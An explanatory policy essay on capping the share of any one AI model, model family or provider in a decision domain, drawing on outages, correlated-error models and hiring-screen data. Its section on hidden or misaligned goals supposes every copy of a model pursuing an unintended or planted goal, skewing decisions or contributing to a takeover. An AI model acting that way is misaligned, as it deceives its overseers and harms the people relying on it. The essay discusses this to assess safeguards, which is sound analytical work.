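# Capping the deployment share of any one AI system as a safety measure

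## What a cap on an AI system's share would do, and which failures it targets

A share cap limits the fraction of a decision domain that any one AI model or provider may serve. A decision domain is all decisions of one kind in one place, such as all consumer loan approvals in a country, and a provider is the company that builds or supplies the AI system. Under a 30 per cent cap on loan approvals, a country's banks could together send at most three in ten applications to any one provider's software. The cap is meant to prevent a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems and one fault can make all those systems fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The hope is that in a polyculture, where decision-makers use different systems, the same fault would reach only some of them.

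No government appears to enforce such a cap on AI. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have proposed a similar remedy for algorithms that shut the same people out of work everywhere, and Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a rule against a military relying on one company for its AI. Others share the concern but don't propose a numerical limit. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) recommend keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading companies rather like public utilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns of a "digital monoculture" and wants more competition among AI developers.

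A cap differs from a break-up by a competition authority, which changes ownership but may leave both halves of the company selling the same model. A fault in that model would then still reach the customers of both. Unlike a ban, a cap leaves a product on sale up to the limit. Some purchasing rules require a second supplier without specifying its share, so a buyer can comply by giving that supplier 5 per cent of the work and leaving the other 95 per cent exposed to one company's faults.

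A cap also sets the minimum number of suppliers a domain needs. If each supplier may hold at most a fraction *c* of the domain, serving all of it takes at least 1/*c* suppliers, rounded up. A 50 per cent cap requires at least two suppliers, and a 20 per cent cap at least five. A 30 per cent cap requires at least four, because three suppliers at their limit would leave a tenth of the decisions unserved.

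The same gap opens if one of the four suppliers drops out. The other three can lawfully take only 90 per cent of the work, and the rest has to wait, go to human staff, or go to one of the three in breach of the cap. A regulator who wants the rule to work when a supplier fails therefore needs either one supplier more than the minimum (five for a 30 per cent cap) or a clause that suspends the cap in an emergency.

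Five systems may be hard to find among the best models. Vipra and Korinek point out that training a leading model costs a great deal while running it for one more customer costs very little, which pushes the market toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier, so some of the five systems used under a cap might be weaker ones.

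### Model, model family or provider

A regulator has to decide whether the cap applies to each model, each provider or each model family. A model is a single trained system, and a provider may supply many of them. A model family is a group of models that descend from the same base model or training data and so may share faults.

A cap on a provider's share also limits every model that only that provider sells. Under a cap on models alone, one provider could still serve an entire domain with four models, each under 30 per cent, all running on the same servers. A defect in only one model would leave the other three working, but all four would fail if the servers lost power.

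Model families cause a different difficulty because they cross company lines. Vipra and Korinek describe how Meta made its model LLaMA available to outside researchers, who built many fine-tuned versions, or copies trained further for particular uses. Other developers trained open models, such as Alpaca, on the outputs of closed ones. Four providers could each sell a descendant of LLaMA and easily comply with a provider cap, even if all four models had inherited the same blind spot. Only a cap on the family would cover this case, and somebody would have to establish each model's ancestry to apply it.

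### Outages and forced withdrawals

A cap helps most clearly when a supplier suddenly stops working. The best-known recent case involved ordinary security software. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a program that monitors computers for intrusions. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small configuration file meant to gather data on new attack techniques. The file contained bad data, which CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed because of a bug. When the program loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside its bounds, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27. Machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines.

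Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a company that insures against cloud failures, put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage hit 125 of those companies, including all six airlines and about three quarters of the health and banking firms. Health and banking bore 57 per cent of the loss but had 20 per cent of the revenue, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million in total. The estimate was made within a week and excludes everyone outside the Fortune 500. Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes for which the faulty update was live. CrowdStrike's *Channel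 File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

A 30 per cent cap applied to the whole market would not have prevented this, because the market was already diverse by the usual standards and CrowdStrike's share was well below the cap. *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022* (Suby, 2023) gave CrowdStrike 15.1 per cent of worldwide revenue from software that protects company computers, behind Microsoft at 18.9 per cent. Seventeen other named vendors and many smaller ones shared the rest. The analyst firm Canalys later put CrowdStrike's share at 18.5 per cent for the second quarter of 2023, a figure CrowdStrike publicised.

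A cap could have restricted CrowdStrike only if it had been much lower or had covered a narrower domain, such as the computers that run American airlines. Even for airlines the evidence is thin, because Parametrix counted how many lost money, not what fraction of their machines ran CrowdStrike. A cap on a whole market also lets each company run one product on all its machines, so a failure in that product can completely halt an airline even when the supplier's market share is modest.

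After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send configuration files first to a small group of machines and then to gradually larger ones. It already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but the configuration files had skipped those steps. The remedy did not limit CrowdStrike's market share, and it would catch a crash of this sort early even if every company in the world were a customer.

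AI providers depend on routine updates too. On the night of 9 June 2025, a scheduled operating system update on OpenAI's servers restarted a network service. The service clashed with another program, and the servers lost their network connections. OpenAI dated the start to 11:36 p.m. Pacific time. The error rate peaked the next morning at about 35 per cent for ChatGPT users and about 25 per cent for the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, and full recovery took more than fifteen hours, until 3 p.m.

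If a country had run all its loan approvals through that API, a quarter of the requests would have failed at the peak. With OpenAI handling 30 per cent of approvals, the figure would have been 7.5 per cent, provided the other suppliers used separate infrastructure and stayed up. Some of those failed requests could have moved to a competitor with spare computing capacity. The benefit of this reduction depends on the domain, because a loan applicant can usually try again that afternoon, while a soldier under fire needs advice immediately.

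Capping each model separately would do little against an outage that affects several of a company's models at once. Sharma's *You're not alone* (2026) reported that on 24 August 2026 a single problem raised error rates on several models from the AI company Anthropic, including Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Five weeks later another fault affected Anthropic's chat service, API and coding tool together. The log in Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2026) shows that most services recovered within an hour, but many users could not sign in for part of that hour, so having several models to choose from did not help them.

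Some withdrawals affect only particular models. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for everyone because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Both models came back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people and said the company's other models would stay available. A cap on each model's share would have limited the disruption, and customers could also fall back on an older model from the same company. If the order had covered the whole company, only a cap on each provider's share would have helped.

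### Shared errors and bias

If a model misjudges a certain kind of case, every copy of it makes the same mistake. If one model screens all the job applications in a city and wrongly marks down people with a gap in their work history, those people may find no employer willing to look at them. Under a 30 per cent cap, at least 70 per cent of the applications would go through something else.

A cap helps people whom one system wrongly rejects only if the other systems judge differently. Two systems have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If the correlation is strong, the cap changes little except which vendor's system rejects the person. Limiting the share of a model family is more likely to help than limiting the share of a provider, though models with no common ancestor may still have learned the same prejudice from similar data.

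Bias is also harder to notice than an outage. Users see error messages within minutes, but a skewed screening model returns normal-looking scores, perhaps for years. Besides limiting the damage, a polyculture makes bias easier to notice, because an auditor can investigate cases where one system rejects an applicant and another accepts the same person. These disagreements don't arise if every employer uses the same model.

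### Security flaws

An attacker who learns to manipulate a model can try the same trick on every organisation that runs it. One common trick is a jailbreak, an input that gets round a model's safeguards. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which extract specific pieces of information, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden uses. It thought people would probably find universal ones eventually.

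Whether a cap helps depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster might discover a form of words that makes a lending model approve bad loans. By limiting how many lenders use that model, a cap reduces the number of possible victims and makes the discovery less valuable, unless the trick also works on competitors' models.

A cap would not stop someone from using a model to break into a power company's network, because that person needs only one model that will help, whatever its market share. By keeping more suppliers in business, a cap may even give that person more chances to find a model with weak safeguards.

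### Hidden or misaligned goals

The most speculative failure, and potentially the most serious, is a hidden goal shared by every copy of a model. Training might produce a goal that the developers did not intend and have not detected, or an insider might plant one. The copies could then act together without communicating, since all of them could respond in the same way to the same public event.

A cap would limit the fraction of decisions that such a model handles. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of decisions, as it might with a model that quietly steers loans toward a favoured company, the cap would reduce the harm proportionally. Seizing power depends instead on whether the compromised share is large enough to prevail over the rest. Bad advice from 30 per cent of an army's AI systems could lose a battle, but it would be less likely to lead to a takeover of the country if the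 other 70 per cent worked as intended and their users resisted.

The protection again assumes that the other systems do not have the same goal, which becomes doubtful if developers train on one another's outputs. Separate caps for separate domains leave another gap, since one model could hold a 30 per cent share of each of lending, hiring and military advice at once. A share cap also counts only decisions in the domains it covers, so it would not apply to the copies a provider runs inside its own company, where a model with a hidden goal could do damage without serving any outside customers.

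## When spreading decisions over several models reduces total harm

Spreading decisions over several models makes total failure much rarer but partial failure more common. Suppose each of four models has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. If one model serves the whole domain, the chance of total failure is 1 per cent a year. If each model serves a quarter, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one fails is 3.9 per cent.

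Suppose one model makes every decision in a domain and fails in one year out of a hundred. If four models each make a quarter of the decisions and each fails equally often, the same number of decisions fail on average. If harm is proportional to the number of decisions that fail, a share cap spreads the harm over more years without reducing it. The cap reduces total harm only if having every decision fail at once is worse than having a quarter of them fail on four separate occasions.

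The benefit of using several models depends on how steeply harm rises with the size of the failure. If harm grows with the square of the share that fails, a failure in a quarter of the domain does a sixteenth of the harm of a failure in all of it, and using four models instead of one cuts the expected harm by about 74 per cent. If even a small failure does as much harm as a total one, using four models nearly quadruples the expected harm. That could happen if every model in a defence ministry had access to the same secret plans, because a leak from any one model would expose all of them.

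### Why a large failure may do more than proportional harm

Repairs take longer when many machines fail together than when failures are scattered. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models this effect in a network whose machines run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities, which means one attack can disable many of them at once. The CrowdStrike recovery, which took days, followed this pattern.

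Spreading decisions over several models can also reduce total harm when reserves can absorb small failures but not large ones. A hospital with spare staff may cope if its software fails on one ward but not if it fails on every ward. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) uses a loss function in which harm is zero until a shock passes a threshold and then rises in proportion. In the paper's analysis, concentration among AI models makes errors more correlated, so extreme shocks become more likely and the average loss rises. The link from concentration to correlation is assumed in the analysis, not measured.

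Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, described a similar warning from a reinsurance firm, which added that such losses are hard to model. Insurers have a commercial reason to stress these risks, since some want to exclude AI from their policies. Still, an insurer that could pay a thousand claims spread over a century can go bankrupt if they all arrive in one year.

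*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds in a simulation that a fleet of AI agents built on one base model needs roughly five times as much capital in reserve as a fleet of independent agents. Adding more agents on the same base model provides no diversification benefit, because they all fail together.

Many mistakes are no worse for each person when they happen to many people at once. A bad film recommendation wastes one person's evening, whether or not a million other people also get a bad one. Decisions like this are poor candidates for a cap, and so are domains where staff can easily take over from the AI system.

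The figure of 1 in 100 million holds only if the four models fail independently. If a tenth of each model's failures came from something that disables all four, such as the loss of a shared data centre, the chance of a total failure would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is a hundred thousand times higher, but still a tenth of the chance when relying on one model.

AI services run by separate companies sometimes fail at the same time. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes a morning in September 2026 when Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok developed problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 Eastern time. OpenAI's ChatGPT followed at 10:43, and the three outages overlapped for more than an hour. Customers who leave one service might overload the next, but Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence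 that this had happened to ChatGPT. The outages may have been a coincidence. If customers switching services did cause one of them, a cap would need to be paired with a requirement for spare capacity.

### What a cap costs in accuracy

The four models in the first example were equally good. In practice one is usually better than the others, and a cap forces some people to use a worse one. If the best model errs in 1 per cent of cases and the others in 2 per cent, a 30 per cent cap raises the average error rate to 1.7 per cent, because the other models handle 70 per cent of cases.

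In a country with a million loan decisions a year, that means 7,000 extra mistakes. In return, the cap almost eliminates a 1 per cent annual chance of total failure. The cap is worthwhile only if the harm of a total failure exceeds the harm of four separate failures, each affecting a quarter of decisions, by more than the harm of 700,000 ordinary mistakes. A one-day outage would affect only about 2,700 applications, so it would not justify the cap unless the knock-on damage were enormous, but a bias that went unnoticed for several years might.

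A cap causes far fewer extra mistakes if the alternatives are nearly as good as the leading model. If the other models have an error rate of 1.1 per cent, the average under the cap is 1.07 per cent, and the extra mistakes drop from 7,000 to 700. The break-even point falls to 70,000 mistakes. A cap therefore adds fewer mistakes in a domain where several companies sell similar products than in one with a clear leader.

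The distribution of risk also matters. Customers of a bank that has to use the weaker model face twice the risk of a wrong decision, while customers of other banks face no extra risk, and an average doesn't show that difference.

### A worked model: fertiliser advice in Morocco

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) uses one formula to combine the accuracy lost by spreading decisions over several models with the benefit of doing so. Each farm uses one model to decide how much nitrogen, phosphate and potash to apply. A model's error on a farm has two parts, one common to every farm that uses the model and one specific to that farm. Across thousands of farms, the specific errors nearly cancel out because some farms apply too much and others too little. The common errors add up because they are in the same direction on every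 farm that uses the model.

For a large number of farms, the total loss is approximately

*L* = ½ Σ *qᵢrᵢ* + ½ *λρ* Σ *qᵢ*²*rᵢ*

Here *qᵢ* is the share of farms that use model *i*, and *rᵢ* is that model's average squared error, which Belgaid calls its risk. The first sum is the farms' own loss from bad advice. The second is the harm to everyone else, for example from fertiliser running into rivers. The common-error share *ρ* is the fraction of a model's risk common to all its users, and the externality weight *λ* sets how much the wider harm counts. At a weight of 1, an error identical on every farm would harm the rest of society as much as it harmed the farms.

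If all the models are equally accurate, with risk *r*, the formula simplifies to *L* = ½*r*(1 + *λρ* × HHI). The HHI, or Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, is the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 when one model serves every farm and 0.25 when four models serve a quarter each. Moving from one model to four equal ones therefore cuts the wider harm by three quarters and leaves the farms' own loss unchanged. A 30 per cent share cap keeps the HHI at or below 0.28, its value when three models have 30 per cent each and a fourth has 10 per cent.

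With two models of unequal accuracy, diversifying has a price. Moving 1 per cent of farms from the better model to the worse one slightly raises the farms' own loss. It also cuts the better model's common-error term by about 2 per cent, because the formula squares the shares. The move reduces total loss if

*λ* > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (2*ρr*₁)

For risks of 1.0 and 1.1 and a common-error share of 0.25, this threshold is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. Diversifying is then worthwhile even if society gives the wider harm fairly little weight.

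That result assumes the two models' common errors are independent. If they are correlated, farms moved to the second model still suffer some of the first model's mistakes. The threshold weight rises to about 0.42 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 55 at 0.95. Above a correlation of roughly 0.953, no weight is high enough, because the second model adds as much common error as it removes.

Belgaid applied the formula to published test results for nine families of machine learning models, from linear regression to methods that combine many decision trees. The test data covered 132,017 combinations of crop and location in five Moroccan cereal systems. For each crop, Belgaid took the three most accurate models and looked for the shares that minimised total loss without raising average risk by more than 10 per cent. The table compares those shares with an equal split between the three models.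 Both reductions are relative to giving every farm the best model.

| Crop | Best model's share under the 10% limit | Reduction in modelled loss | Reduction with equal thirds | Rise in average risk with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley, rainfed | 91.0% | 11.25% | 16.36% | 88% |
| Maize, grain | 82.1% | 21.34% | 13.76% | 94% |
| Maize, silage | 57.0% | 41.53% | 45.32% | 23% |
| Wheat, irrigated | 91.7% | 10.89% | 19.35% | 81% |
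| Wheat, rainfed | 90.4% | 12.04% | 11.46% | 99% |

The modelled loss fell by 19.41 per cent on average, with a range of 10.89 to 41.53 per cent. Silage maize gained most because its second-best model had only 17 per cent more risk than the best, whereas for irrigated wheat the second-best had more than twice the risk.

These shares don't support a 30 per cent cap. Under the accuracy limit, the best model kept 57 to 92 per cent of farms, so having a minority on other models was enough to produce a benefit. Splitting farms equally among three models, the closest arrangement to a 30 per cent cap, broke the accuracy limit for every crop. For two crops, it also reduced total loss by less than the unequal shares did.

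The reductions depend on Belgaid's assumptions that the common-error share is 0.25, the externality weight is 20, and the models' common errors are independent. A weight of 20 is very high. With a common-error share of 0.25, it makes the wider harm from a monoculture five times the farms' own loss. Belgaid also tried 600 combinations of crop, common-error share, weight and accuracy limit, and diversifying helped in 69 per cent of them. That figure depends on which values Belgaid chose, so it is not the probability that diversifying would help in reality.

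Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions. When Belgaid set the correlation between models to 0.5, the reductions shrank to between 1.19 and 15.94 per cent, and at 0.95 or above they practically disappeared. The three best models for every crop were boosting methods, which build a prediction from many simple models in sequence. They also used the same six facts about location and soil, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

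The test data are also weak because the models only had to reproduce the recommendations of Fertimap, a publicly accessible Moroccan service, and nobody measured how the crops responded to the fertiliser. For irrigated wheat, the best model left only 0.004 per cent of the variation in those recommendations unexplained, so its error would still be tiny if it doubled. The study is useful mainly for showing that a regulator would have to measure the size of the common errors, their correlation and the wider harm they do.

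A regulator could also limit the correlation directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) tentatively suggests a maximum correlation of 0.5 between the models used by the most important financial institutions. Such a limit might become harder to meet as models improve. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable language models behaved more alike, which made prices more accurate when the models had good information but did damage when they all received the same misinformation. Experiments would need to test how closely the errors of different companies' language models match outside a simulation.

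### Why firms may choose the same algorithm anyway

Belgaid's farms harm other people, which gives a regulator a familiar reason to intervene. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also leave its own users worse off, even if it never breaks down.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm therefore gets the algorithm's second choice.

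Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm with an unwelcome property. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their human evaluators. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice. The firm that hires second then prefers a fresh opinion to the other firm's leftovers.
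- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, then by the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. The firm would then do just as well with its evaluator, and by the second condition it would do better if its competitor used an evaluator too. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, even though both would be better off using evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

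A 50 per cent cap would help here. When the firms are indifferent between the algorithm and their own evaluators, the firm that must return to its evaluator loses nothing, and the other gains because its competitor no longer picks from the same list. Once the algorithm was slightly better, neither firm would switch voluntarily, so the market would not correct the problem without a rule or an agreement.

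The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms hired people worth about 4 per cent less than they would have with human evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect disappears under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, and when the algorithm is nearly perfect, since both firms then hire the best people.

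Peng and Garg (*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, 2024) found a much larger advantage for polyculture in a market with many firms where candidates also choose between offers. Hedden and Raghavan (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026) explain why this result depends on the kind of errors the algorithms make. Under polyculture, a candidate needs a high score from only one firm. If extreme errors are very rare, the highest scores go to the best candidates, and the market ends up hiring only them as the number of firms grows. If extreme errors are common, the highest scores are mostly flukes, and hiring becomes no better than a lottery.

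#### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in the hiring model, firms acting in their own interest hire people worth at least half as much in total as the best possible arrangement would produce. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, in every equilibrium, meaning a situation where no firm can gain by changing its choice alone. The price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is therefore at most 2.

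The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, firm by firm. In the equilibrium, some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to other firms by its turn. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium achieves at least half too, because it includes their value. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available when the firms' turns come. Each firm could then switch to the source of advice it uses in the best arrangement and expect to get at least its share of that remaining value. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best total.

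The limit depends on the assumption that, for any two candidates, a source is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everybody else. A source with a systematic bias against some group could violate this. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for some bias with a parameter *δ*, where the probability of the right order is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the wrong order. The limit then becomes 1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)², which is about 2.6 for a *δ* of 0.2 and 5 for a *δ* of 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, though Kleinberg and colleagues call their example of this unrealistic.

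Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, but losing half the value of all hires would be a serious failure, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a cap is unnecessary. The worst case doesn't show that a cap is needed either. In their example of a loss close to half, all the firms use one shared ranking that reliably identifies only the best candidate. They would do best if they all switched to a different shared ranking, which places the top two candidates near the front. That outcome would also be a monoculture, and a cap would prevent the firms from reaching it.

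The theorem also leaves out much of the harm a share cap is meant to limit. It assumes that no hire has negative value, which excludes employees who do more harm than good. It concerns the quality of rankings in normal use, so it doesn't bound the harm from an outage or an attack.

#### Combining models instead of separating them

Hedden and Raghavan use the price of anarchy result to argue that market forces limit the damage. If every competitor relies on the same algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. They also doubt that polyculture would produce independent errors, because human recruiters share many prejudices and algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

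Hedden and Raghavan find that polyculture has one clear advantage, which is more exploration. In one simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, people could permanently abandon a good option that had an unlucky start. When separate groups kept separate records, some groups kept using it, and the combined records more often showed which option was better. Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds in general over a long enough period. However, they note that companies such as Google and Netflix already try options that look worse, to learn about them.

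Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument against separating models is that one system can combine them. An ensemble pools the outputs of several models, for instance by averaging their scores. In their simulated markets, with 1,000 candidates and independent errors, firms hired the best people when they all shared an ensemble. They did almost as well under polyculture, where firms use different models, and worst when they all shared a single ordinary model.

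The same holds in Belgaid's formula. If four equally good models have independent errors, averaging them on every farm reduces the wider harm by as much as giving each model a quarter of the farms. Averaging also cuts each farm's own expected loss by three quarters, while separating the models doesn't reduce it. Running four models for every decision costs more, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting the data for all of them may be impractical. But even where an ensemble is practical, a cap on providers would prohibit one company from selling it to the whole domain. That prohibition would still be useful if the main concern were an outage of the company's servers.

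## Hiring: one vendor screening applicants for 156 employers

The best evidence that one supplier's software can turn away the same people at many organisations comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of those employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Pymetrics gave the researchers the data voluntarily and could not veto their findings.

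### How pymetrics scored applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, 12 of which were the same for every position. The games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that one game measured appetite for risk by having people pop balloons.

Pymetrics built a model for each role using the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job for the client. It trained the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 got the label "do not recommend". This label went to 41.8 per cent of applications.

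Bommasani and colleagues count that label as a rejection, although they could not see whom the employers hired. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read them all. Assuming that the label meant rejection would be less safe in smaller hiring rounds, because earlier research found that recruiters sometimes short-listed 18 to 31 per cent of the people in the bottom half of a ranking.

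Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once was assessed on the same results in every pymetrics application during that time.

### Rejection from every position

Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got a "do not recommend" for all four. Four per cent of those who applied to ten got it for all ten, but that is only about 21 people, because just 522 applied exactly ten times. Some 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so their records can't show whether a second employer would have rejected them too.

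Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied by chance alone. To estimate how many, the researchers kept each position's rejection rate but treated the decisions as independent. For a person who applied to firms X, Y and Z, they estimated how often three random applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected.

If every position rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants independently, about 3 per cent of people with four applications would be rejected everywhere (0.418⁴), and about 0.02 per cent of people with ten. The researchers' baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. The observed share of people rejected everywhere was above that baseline for every number of applications they examined.

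They then ran the same comparison on an older experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies behaved almost as if they decided independently. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 per cent heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may occur only when one provider assesses everybody.

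This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the invented CVs to be equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who judge independently tend to reject the same weak candidates, so some excess over the baseline would appear even if every employer used its own recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this limits the finding. Bana also told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence.

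Repeat applicants may also be unusual, because people who find a job tend to stop applying. Those who reach a tenth application may include a disproportionate number whom the models rate poorly.

### How many applications it takes to get through

A simulation avoids the problem with repeat applicants. Because a model always gives the same output for the same input, pymetrics could work out how each model would have judged applicants it never screened. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11 per cent of the total.

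Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they listed every model that shared at least one applicant with a model that had actually screened that person. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list and counted the people rejected by every model drawn for them.

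That share first fell below 0.1 per cent at 25 applications. If the models had made independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation only puts the applicant in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

A few unlucky people probably account for most of the gap between 10 and 25 models. Someone whom only 11 per cent of the models recommend has about a 6 per cent chance of being rejected by all of 25 models picked at random. In a sample of 939, a rate of 0.1 per cent is less than one person, so the figure of 25 is an estimate about the few people at the extreme of the group. The simulation can't show whether those people were poor candidates or the games gave inaccurate results.

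### Whether to cap models or vendors

The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company. A person who applied to two companies using the same model would get an identical score from both, but few people did so. Most applicants who failed everywhere failed with several different models.

Those models used nearly the same information. If twelve games played in one sitting give a misleading picture of an applicant, every model that relies on them is likely to misjudge that applicant in the same way. A cap on each model's share would not prevent this, since the pattern appeared across pymetrics' 555 models and did not depend on any of them having a large share.

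A cap on the vendor fits the problem better, because another vendor would probably test people differently. Suppose an applicant whom every pymetrics model rejects applies to ten employers. If all ten use pymetrics, they will all reject her. If only three do, and the other seven each independently reject 41.8 per cent of applicants, the chance that all ten reject her falls to about 0.2 per cent. The more the other vendors' tools share pymetrics' mistakes, the smaller the benefit would be.

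But a vendor cap probably would not have applied to pymetrics. It handled 4.2 million applications over four years, or about a million a year, while Google alone received more than three million in 2024, according to what Rishi Bommasani told Smith. Even a cap far below 30 per cent of all hiring would not have restricted the company. The harm arose because some people applied to several of its clients, which can also happen to applicants to a small vendor's clients.

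HireVue, a larger vendor, is a more likely target for a cap. By May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used its algorithms, but these figures don't measure what fraction of their applicants it screened. A regulator could also define the domain more narrowly, for instance as graduate jobs at banks in one city. An applicant tends to look for similar jobs, so a narrow domain would match applicants' experience better than a national one.

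In their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers infer that market concentration matters. They didn't test this directly, since their data come from one vendor and include no comparison between more and less concentrated markets. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that market share is a poor measure of the danger. One company's models can differ a good deal in whom they reject, and models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data or a base model.

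*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested those two kinds of sharing in an earlier laboratory experiment. It divided the observed rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently. A ratio above 1 means the failures fall on the same people more often than chance would explain. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio on three standard datasets. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. The training-data result gives some support to counting models trained on the same data as one family.

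### Racial disparities that an average concealed

The pymetrics records also contained racial disparities. Under US guidance, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applications and 58.3 per cent of White ones. The ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, and pymetrics had reached a similar result in its own analysis.

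Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 10.6 per cent fell below the limit for Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of the total. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions fell below the limit. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

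A cap would reduce the number of applicants screened by one vendor's biased models, but the replacements might be no fairer. Kline's experiment, which used a different method, found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. Checking every position separately would catch disparities of this kind whatever the vendor's market share.

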